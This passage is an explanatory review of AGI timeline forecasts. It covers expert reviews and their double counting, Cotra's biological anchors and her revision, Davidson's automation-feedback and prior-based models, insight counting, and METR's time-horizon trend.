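| Convergence Analysis, 2024 | Colleagues' suggestions, then further reading | No pooling | Most medians 10 to 40 years away |
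| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Five kinds of expert | Informal judgment | AGI before 2030 neither ruled in nor ruled out |
| Sarma and colleagues, 2026 | Knowledge of the field, then wider reading | Types of view and ratings of evidence | Specific years unreliable, the shift toward earlier dates meaningful |

Reviews can also become outdated quickly as forecasts change. Convergence Analysis found no notable expert who had recently moved their forecast much later, but by the time of the RAND review, Kokotajlo had moved his from about 2027 to about 2030. The Metaculus median, which was 2039 when Epoch AI recorded it in October 2022, had moved earlier, to about 2033.

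### A review drafted by language models

Unlike the others, the RAND report was drafted mostly by AI models. Sarma and colleagues gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4.5, which produced the drafts between October and December 2025. The researchers then checked and revised the text over many rounds. They say this let a small team cover more material more quickly.

The team reports that the language models sometimes produced plausible citations with the wrong year, attributed quotations to the wrong people, referred to the wrong version of a paper or cited papers that didn't exist. Some drafts contained outdated information, confused separate concepts or overstated the certainty of a source's claims. The team checked the citations against the original sources, and before publication each coauthor independently reviewed every reference, partly with the help of language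 models. They saw no sign that the errors favoured a particular conclusion, but they acknowledge that different models might share the same blind spots.

The report still contains some mistakes. For example, when it compares the AI Impacts survey's dates for HLMI and FAOL, it uses Müller and Bostrom's weaker definition of HLMI, although its own summary gives the correct one.

The report also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's claim that expert predictions resembled those of non-experts, which rested on the misread spreadsheet column. Checking the citation wouldn't have caught the error, because the paper exists and makes the claim. To catch it, a reviewer has to know what happened after the paper came out, and a human writer could have missed it as easily as a language model.

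### Double counting

The most serious weakness of these reviews is that their sources aren't independent. In Epoch AI's table, Cotra's personal forecast comes from an updated version of her model, which the table also lists among the models. Karnofsky's forecast draws on several of those models. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus, which has its own row. The AI Impacts survey is the only judgment-based source without an obvious link to another, and it has a weight of just 0.08.

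Epoch AI averages the models and the judgments separately, which avoids the worst of the overlap by keeping Cotra's model and her personal forecast out of the same average. The overlap within the judgment group hardly affects the result. Removing both Cotra and Karnofsky and keeping the other weights in proportion raises the chance of arrival by 2050 only from 57% to 59%.

Overlap between sources does much more harm when a reviewer treats their agreement as confirmation. Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and computing models as independent approaches, and conclude that the signal is stronger because all three have moved toward earlier dates. They later acknowledge that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can make their errors correlated. They also cite the 80,000 Hours review as evidence of the movement, alongside the AI Impacts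 survey and the Metaculus forecasts that it summarises.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspects that few people who state a timeline have worked it out for themselves. If so, they may be adjusting to one another's views as though these were independent, when most of what anyone knows comes from about ten people. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums where people often discuss timelines answered a survey about whose views they followed. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra. The respondents were volunteers, and some who named themselves may have been influenced by others more than they realised.

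Statisticians have a simple way to express the cost of such overlap. If n estimates are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With ten sources and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 10 / 3.7, or 2.7. With a correlation of 0.4, it is 2.2. Adding sources barely helps, because at a correlation of 0.3 even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI timelines, so these figures only show how ten sources could carry the weight of two or three.

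Treating overlapping sources as independent can greatly inflate confidence. Suppose that each source, taken alone, would justify multiplying the odds of early AGI by 1.5. Starting from even odds, ten independent sources would raise the odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the ten overlap and are equivalent to only 2.7 independent sources, the odds would rise to about 3 to 1, or 75%.

Forecasters can have good reasons to rely on the same evidence. They should change their minds when they read good research, and several groups may have moved their dates earlier after ChatGPT because it was informative. But in that case, ChatGPT is still one piece of evidence, however many groups responded to it. A careful reviewer would trace what each forecast relies on and count each shared source only once.

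### What a systematic review would need

Sarma and colleagues say that their report is not a systematic review, and none of the other three is either. In a systematic review, researchers decide how they will search and what they will include before they see the results, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

*Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), a review of another AI topic, searched Scopus and Web of Science and found 4,130 records. It reports that 2,608 remained after the first filters and the removal of duplicates, 593 after screening of titles and abstracts, and 72 after examination of the full texts. The review accepted only journal articles and conference papers. The same rule would exclude most work on AGI timelines, including nearly everything in Epoch AI's table.

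*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) is a better template. It has a published protocol, gives the date of its last search and accepts preprints, working papers and grey literature from reputable institutions. A review of timelines would need to accept a wider range of sources, since a forecasting platform or a personal blog might not count as a reputable institution. It could instead require each forecast to have a named event, a date and at least one stated probability. It should also list the sceptics whose views don't meet these requirements, so that readers can see which opinions are missing.

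Researchers combining forecasts would have to choose one definition of AGI in advance and say how they will handle forecasts of other events. Reporting those forecasts separately is safer than guessing how to convert them into AGI dates. The researchers should also choose a pooling rule beforehand and show the result under another rule. Otherwise they could try several rules and report only the date they liked best.

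Finally, the review would need a cut-off date. Epoch AI replaced Samotsvety's numbers with much earlier ones after publishing its review, so people who quoted the page at different times could report different forecasts. A fixed date would prevent this, though the review would soon be out of date. While Sarma and colleagues were writing their review, four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days. Sarma and colleagues say a more systematic treatment of the literature would be valuable, which suggests they knew of none in early 2026.

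## Estimates from trends in computing and research

When Epoch AI averaged model-based forecasts in 2023, it gave two models a combined 78% of the weight. One estimates when somebody could afford as much computation as human intelligence seems to require. The other estimates how likely AI research is to succeed soon, given how long it has failed. In both, a forecaster supplies growth rates and other inputs, some of which researchers can measure, and the model calculates a date from them without anyone having to name a year for AGI.

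### The biological anchors model

*Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, estimates when someone will be able to pay to train transformative AI. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said that she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. The report measures training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

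Cotra starts with the human brain, which probably performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. She takes 10¹⁵ as a central value and multiplies it by ten, because engineers' designs are often less efficient than nature's. A neural network running at the resulting 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out as she was finishing the report, had about 10¹¹.

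Larger networks need more training data, and Cotra used measurements of existing networks to estimate how much a brain-sized one would need. The training compute also depends on what she calls the horizon, roughly how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company might not get it for years. She considered short, medium and long horizons, and each step up multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

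Three other anchors use different comparisons with biology.

| Anchor | Source of the figure | FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
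| Lifetime | A brain's computation while growing up (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds) | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since neurons appeared (10²⁰ animals, 10⁵ FLOP per second each, for 10¹⁶ seconds) | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, long horizon | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors applies. Each anchor's figure is the middle of a wide range, and Epoch AI gives 10⁵² as the upper end for evolution.

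Cotra then assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to reach the same performance every two to three years.

How much compute a developer can buy depends on its price and the developer's budget. In 2020, a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra assumed that this would double about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of GDP.

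Transformative AI (TAI) becomes affordable in the first year when

FLOP required ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars available

Under the medium-horizon anchor, training in 2020 would have required 10³³ FLOP and cost $10¹⁶, more than a century of world output. By 2040, the requirement has halved eight times, to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and the number of FLOP a dollar buys has doubled eight times, to 2.6 × 10¹⁹. Training then costs about $150 billion and the largest budget is about $180 billion, so the budget first covers the cost just before 2040.

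Cotra ran this calculation for all six anchors, with a range of values around each. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. This forecast is later than the single medium-horizon date partly because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require much more compute.

### From growth rates to dates

If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

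years = ln(FLOP required / FLOP today) / ln(growth factor)

Suppose the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This is a reasonable starting point because xAI's Grok-3, released in February of that year, was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows how long it would take to reach two possible compute requirements, both measured with 2025 algorithms.

| Assumed growth per year | Wait for 10³⁰ FLOP | Wait for 10³⁵ FLOP |
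|---|---|---|
| 5x from compute alone | 4.7 years | 11.9 years |
| 15x (5x compute, 3x algorithms) | 2.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 10.7x (3.6x compute, 3x algorithms) | 3.2 years | 8.1 years |

The lower two rows use "effective" compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms that make each operation more useful. All the growth rates are assumptions about the future based on measurements of the recent past. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training compute grows by 4 to 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency by about 3 times. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. The 10.7x row uses the rates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), which come from Epoch AI too. A growth rate of 5x is therefore at the top of the range for training compute.

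These rates are unlikely to hold for twelve years. Crox lists several obstacles to larger training runs, including energy at about 10²⁹ FLOP, data at 10³⁰ and communication within data centers at 10³¹. Reaching 10³⁵ FLOP through physical compute alone would take about 10,000 times the compute at which the last of these obstacles appears. In the seven-year case, better algorithms supply a factor of about 2,300 and physical compute reaches only 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, but that is still beyond the last obstacle.

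Money could run short sooner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI can currently expand their AI compute faster than the world's total stock grows, because others own most of that stock. Within a few years, the two labs may own so much of it that their growth depends on total production. Companies' capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

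If compute growth fell to 2x a year in 2030 while algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the wait would be eight years instead of seven. If algorithmic improvement also fell to 1.5x a year, which is possible because researchers need compute for experiments, the wait would be ten years.

### Do the anchors constrain the date?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computation a brain does is almost no guide to how much an engineered mind needs, because the two would work differently. Aircraft don't flap their wings, and nobody could have predicted the date of the first aircraft flight by measuring how much energy birds use. He also doubted that a steady rate of algorithmic improvement can represent the discovery of a new method, which might make AGI affordable almost at once.

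Both points might justify only a wider range of dates, but Yudkowsky also argued that the forecast was too late. He reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would spend the intervening decades looking for better ones and would probably find some.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 also compared computers with the brain. Computers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power in about 2008, without producing AGI. Paul Christiano, who had helped Cotra with her report, replied that this misreads Moravec. In Christiano's reading, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power before 2010, a $1,000 home machine to have it by 2030, and transformative effects to come between those dates. On that reading, the forecast had not failed when Yudkowsky wrote.

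Carl Shulman gave the main defence of using compute as an input. He argues that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the number of people working on AI has grown by only a few, so compute is the largest source of change and forecasters should model it most carefully. He also thinks that much software progress comes from adapting software to new hardware.

Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced, and asked whether any amount of compute would let 1960s chatbots compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that every algorithm has a range in which extra compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range. Kosoy replied that if so, current algorithms might reach their limit soon, and Cotra's estimates for brain-sized networks, which assume current algorithms, would be unfounded.

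Chess offers evidence for both sides, because whether hardware or software looks more important depends on the standard of play chosen as the target. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than 1,000 times, so hardware looks more important by that measure. If the target is the standard of play in 2015, software looks far more important, because the old programs barely improve with extra compute. Compute trends are informative as long as methods keep improving with scale, and the anchors can't show whether that will continue until AGI.

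A separate objection concerns the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that the thinking of individual worms is irrelevant to how humans evolved, and that Cotra should have taken the result as a sign that her method no longer reflected reality. Alexander replies to this kind of criticism that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days.

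*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responds that averaging can hide errors. If five factors in a rough calculation are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of four to five, which is often good enough. Such a calculation fails if one factor is unrelated to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. The objection is sound, but it applies mostly to the estimate based on evolution, which gets 10% of the weight. The estimates based on brain-sized networks get 65%, and the case against them is Yudkowsky's more general objection.

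The effect of the choice of anchor also depends on the growth rate. With Cotra's growth rates, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about two and a half years, so the 17 factors of ten between the lifetime and evolution anchors span more than 40 years. If growth is 15x a year, the same gap spans about 14 years. A model that assumes fast growth can therefore give a fairly narrow range of dates even though nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of a trillion.

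The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model is a wrapper for the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, will continue. If it does, even a rerun of evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander considers this only one of many background assumptions. But the largest anchors depend mostly on it, since they matter only if growth in computing lasts for decades.

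### Cotra's revision

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved from about 2050 to 2040.

Cotra's estimate moved earlier mainly because she lowered the bar for what AI would have to do. In 2020, she imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine learning, because the resulting systems could help automate the rest. For example, if people needed ten more years to automate science, and AI made their work ten times as fast, they would need only one year.

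A lower bar also reduces the compute required. Cotra had thought that a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that this would require training with long horizons. A system that writes code similar to its training examples could work without that ability. Progress on several benchmarks had also been faster than forecasters expected.

Her forecast therefore shifted partly because she changed the event she was forecasting. Someone still forecasting when a system could do nearly all remote work would have less reason to move their date by a decade, unless they also accepted that automated AI research would quickly lead to such a system.

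Other evidence pointed to later dates. Before ChatGPT came out, Cotra wrote that she was surprised companies had not found more commercial uses for language models. A 2022 paper on the Chinchilla model also found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's size, while her report had assumed it would grow more slowly.

A discovery about how to train models more efficiently can move an AGI forecast in either direction, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. For a given level of performance, better training reduces the compute required. Cotra had instead fixed the size of the model by reference to the brain, so a rule that calls for more data per parameter raised her estimate of the compute required. This is a strange result of fixing the model's size, and one reader objected that such a discovery could only bring AGI closer.

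Readers also noticed that her probabilities imply almost a 4% chance per year between 2036 and 2040, but only 1% per year in the decade after. She replied that spending on AI was rising rapidly from a low base and could not do so forever. If the boom ended without TAI, inputs would grow more slowly, and TAI would be less likely to arrive in each later year.

Another reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested that it doubled every year.

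### Letting AI speed up research

In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a model in which AI contributes to its own development, a factor missing from Cotra's 2020 model. Davidson's model tracks effective compute and links it to the share of work AI could do, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020.

An important input is how much more effective compute it takes to go from AI that can do a little of this work to AI that can do all of it. According to Crox, Davidson's central estimate is that going from 1% of the work to 20% takes a 100-fold increase, and going from 20% to 100% takes a further 10,000-fold increase. At past growth rates, the second increase would take developers several years.

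Two kinds of feedback can shorten that time. When AI can do about 20% of the work, investors realise how valuable it could become and spend much more on chips and research. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms. This raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the research.

A simplified version shows why this feedback has most of its effect late. Suppose that research needs every one of its tasks, that AI does its share instantly, and that people move to the tasks that remain. If AI does a fraction f of the work, research speeds up by

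1 / (1 − f)

When AI does 20% of the research, progress is only 1.25 times as fast. It is twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Davidson's more detailed model shows a similar pattern. In Crox's updated run, AI barely changes the overall pace of progress until it is doing more than 80% of AI research, and effective compute then grows about ten-billion-fold in two years.

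The original central date for AI that could do all economic tasks was about 2040 in Crox's account and 2043 in Alexander's. Crox made two changes:

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original, as Crox gives it | 2040 |
| With Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a new estimate of what AI could already do | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

The growth rates are well supported. Effective compute was growing by about 12x a year, while Davidson's settings implied 2.5x. The other change relies much more on judgment. Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research, and combined this with Davidson's gap to estimate how much more effective compute full automation would take. The result was 2 × 10³² FLOP (with 2022 algorithms), compared with 10³⁶ in the original. Crox admits the 2.5% is hard to ground in data and considers anything from 1% to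 10% plausible.

Crox's three scenarios put full automation in 2026, in 2027 or 2028, and in about 2035, with an average of 2030. In the 2035 scenario, current systems can do only 1% of AI research, the gap is a hundred times wider, and progress in both chips and algorithms slows sharply.

The model also omits two delays, one between inventing a better algorithm and training a system that uses it, and one between AI becoming able to do a task and people using it for that task. Both omissions make the feedback too fast. The model also assumes that capability rises smoothly with effective compute, so it can't represent a type of task that stays out of reach however large AI models become.

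### How biological anchors aged

Alexander thinks Cotra's report used a good model with one bad input. He credits her with foreseeing the rise in spending on data centers and the steady returns to larger models. By his calculation, her figures and Davidson's implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, but growth was 10.7x according to Epoch AI's data. Crox gives 2.5x and 12x instead, which lead to the same conclusion. Most of the error comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the assumed 30%.

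Cotra had taken her estimate mainly from a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 program fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on improving results on the image test, but could not yet run a comparable test of a transformative model. Later research found that the measured rate varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task and is faster for harder tasks.

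If algorithms instead improve threefold a year in the medium-horizon example above, and everything else stays the same, the requirement falls to 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2030 and the cost to about $11 billion. The two lines cross later that year, a decade earlier than in the original example.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Nostalgebraist pointed to the same weakness, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for safety, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than the model assumed. Hobbhahn also noticed that the model was overconfident because it used single values for rates of improvement instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

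*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that Cotra's forecast was bad and Yudkowsky's much better, and that her report probably led funders to choose worse policies. It also disputes Alexander's claim that no new method has disrupted the trend. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't include.

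Alexander agrees that this change matters but thinks it is too small to explain the model's error. A commenter adds that long answers soon become more expensive than hiring people, so developers can't rely on them indefinitely. The change does weaken the link between training compute and ability, but it is a smaller break than the one Alexander thought Yudkowsky was predicting. So far, developers have used it alongside larger training runs, not in place of them.

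Cotra's late date may also reflect what seemed plausible when she chose the model's inputs. If she had started with a much higher rate of algorithmic progress, the model would have given a date that people in 2020 would have found absurdly early, and she or her reviewers might have adjusted something else to compensate. Nobody can test this now, but any model with many uncertain inputs carries this risk if its author can see the result while choosing them.

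No updated model has been tested yet, because only the arrival of AGI, or a long delay, can show whether it is accurate. Crox's version of Davidson's model, which uses both Epoch AI's growth rates and the guess about how much research AI could already do, gives a date of about 2030. Alexander says this matches current opinion, but many of the forecasts it agrees with use the same data.

Two of the anchors, which together made up a quarter of Cotra's weights, can now be partly tested against real models. GPT-4 used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the lifetime anchor, without being transformative. The short-horizon anchor of 10³⁰ FLOP assumes 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since then, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and another year of 15x growth would bring the total to 1.8 × 10³⁰. If the models of 2026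 are then not transformative, either the anchor was too low or the threefold rate exaggerates progress on the tasks that matter, as Cotra suspected in 2020.

Sarma and colleagues report that models of this type now give central estimates for the arrival of AGI in the 2030s. They recommend that independent teams challenge the models' assumptions and compare predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers do.

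### Counting the years of failure

Davidson had earlier tried to forecast AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), using only when research began, how much effort had gone into it and the fact that it had not succeeded. His method extends Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of an event from the number of times it has and hasn't happened.

Suppose that the chance of success in the first year was 1/N. In a simple version of the method, the chance in the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. Multiplying the chances of failing in each of the following m years gives a product in which most terms cancel, so

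chance of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

From 1956, when AI got its name, to 2026 is 70 years. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance in the next ten years is 10/379, or about 2.6%. The result depends heavily on the first-year chance:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next 10 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 71 |
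| 1/50 | 7.8% | 119 |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 169 |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 369 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 |

Laplace's own rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. Epoch AI explains that Davidson rejects this starting value and looks for a more sensible one by comparing AGI with other goals people have pursued.

Seventy failures count against a high starting value much more than a low one, because someone who began at 1/300 already expected to fail for a long time. Davidson therefore gives weights to several rules and updates the weights as failures accumulate. If two rules with first-year chances of 1/2 and 1/300 have equal weight in 1956, the probability of 70 failures in a row is 1.4% under the first and 81% under the second, so the first has less than 2% of the weight by 2026.

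With a first-year chance of 1/300, the starting date makes little difference. If AGI research began in 2012, with the rise of deep learning, there are only 14 years of failure to count, and the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 2.6% to 3.1%.

The definition of an attempt matters much more. Counting each calendar year as one attempt treats a year with a handful of researchers like a year with many thousands. Suppose instead that each attempt is a fixed amount of effort and that effort doubles every ten years. The next decade would then contain about as much effort as the previous seventy years, so it would count as about 70 attempts instead of ten. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of AGI within the decade would be 70/439, or 16%.

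Davidson's combined forecast puts the chance of AGI at 6% by 2030 and only 20% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. Such figures are a useful starting point for someone who hasn't yet looked at what AI can do, but they are poor final estimates. As long as AGI didn't arrive, the method treats a year in which AI learned to write working programs the same as a year without progress.

### Counting insights

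The Median Group, a research organisation, tried to measure progress toward AGI by counting research insights. According to Epoch AI, the method starts from a list of past insights at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s. A straight line fitted to the insights since 1945 gives the rate of new insights. The model combines this rate with a probability distribution for the share of the insights needed for AGI that people already have.

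Users can enter their own estimate of that share or choose a Pareto distribution, which leaves a substantial chance that the total is many times larger than the number found so far. The version in Epoch AI's review gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 10% by 2060 and 15% by 2100.

Here too, a simple case shows what drives the result. Suppose that researchers have found n of the necessary insights and will find m more over some period. With one simple Pareto distribution, the chance that they complete the set in that period is

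m / (n + m)

If a list has 100 insights and grows by one a year, the chance of AGI within 25 years is 25/125, or 20%. Someone with stricter criteria might keep only every second entry, which leaves 50 insights and a rate of one every two years. The chance is still 20%, because the number of insights on the list and the number expected in the next 25 years both fall by half.

The estimate depends on the balance between old and recent entries. If the compiler drops 50 of the oldest insights and keeps the recent ones, the chance rises to 25/75, or 33%. Adding 100 old results from logic and statistics lowers it to 25/225, or 11%. People have to judge which discoveries count, which is especially hard for recent ones because nobody knows yet which will matter.

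Another weakness is that the straight line assumes a constant rate of discovery. Researchers may have found the easiest insights first, which would make the forecast too early, or the growing number of researchers may speed up discovery, which would make it too late. Counting insights also leaves out progress from building larger models with existing ideas. If current methods need only more compute to reach AGI, the number of missing insights could already be close to zero, and the historical rate of discovery would be of little use for predicting the date.

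## Estimates from trends in measured capability

Forecasters who start from inputs such as training compute, years of effort or research insights have to guess how much ability those inputs will produce. They can also measure what successive AI models can do, fit a trend, and extend it to a level they take to be AGI. The best-known trend of this kind is in METR's time horizon, the measure used in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks.

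### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure of task length, which is the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. It used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

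Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. METR used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as the length of each task, except for 21 tasks whose length researchers estimated. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or failure.

METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

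Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that this chance falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 16 hours. If its 80% horizon is 3.2 hours, a logistic curve through those two points, plotted against the natural log of task length, has a slope (β) of about 0.86. That curve gives the model a 31% chance of completing a task that takes a person a 40-hour week and a 1.5% chance on one that takes a 2,000-hour working year.

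Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the ratio varies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost eleven.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long the model can work alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for new results, explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it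 always completed about a third and always failed about a third. Something other than length evidently makes many of these tasks easy or hard for a model.

### The series since 2019

The horizons below are METR's estimates, as reported by Kwa and colleagues, The Decoder, and Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
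| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper limit over 20 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this growth rate more than any single model's horizon. If METR's four-hour tasks happened to be easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change.

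In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a setting that discourages extreme curves. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

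The start date makes much more difference. Before the March correction, the new tasks gave these rates:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days |
| 2023 | 131 days |
| 2024 | 89 days |

The trend from 2024 is based on only a few leading models, so one or two surprising results can shift it. The trend from 2019 is steadier, but it includes models like GPT-2 that developers built and trained very differently from today's. Part of the recent speed may also be a one-off gain from teaching models to reason at length, which began with o1. Forecasters who use the series have tended to choose doubling times near the fast end. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at about four months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

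### From sixteen hours to a working year

To extend the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon and a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / horizon today)

The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. It has to grow 125-fold to reach 2,000 hours, the length of a working year, which takes seven doublings. The same model's 80% horizon is roughly three hours, estimated as about a fifth of 16 hours, and reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 9.4 doublings.

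| Doubling time | One working year at 50% success | One working year at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 196 days | End of 2029 | Spring 2031 |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview. Starting from four hours would make the dates in the last column five to twelve weeks earlier.

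In 2025, Kwa and colleagues chose an easier target, completing tasks that take a person a month (167 hours) with 50% success, and expected models to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. Even at the slowest growth rate in the table, it would reach 167 hours by early 2028, before their range begins.

An error in the level of the horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If all the horizons are ten times too long, the target is 3.3 doublings further away, which adds ten months at the fastest rate and 21 months at the slowest. Such an error could arise from the choice of people used to time the tasks. Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the programmers who maintained it. Models' success rates on these tasks matched their horizons only when the contractors'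 time was used as the task length. Today's horizons would be much shorter if they were measured against experienced staff, but with a doubling time of four months, the correction would add only nine to 17 months.

That reasoning holds only if the error is the same for short and long tasks. If METR overstates long tasks more than short ones, it also overstates the rate of growth, and the dates could be off by much more.

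### The top of the scale

To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When a model solves nearly everything, the data no longer show the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, and a horizon of 20 hours fits them about as well as one of 60. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly reached that point. The interval for its horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months a doubling. David Rein of METR described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

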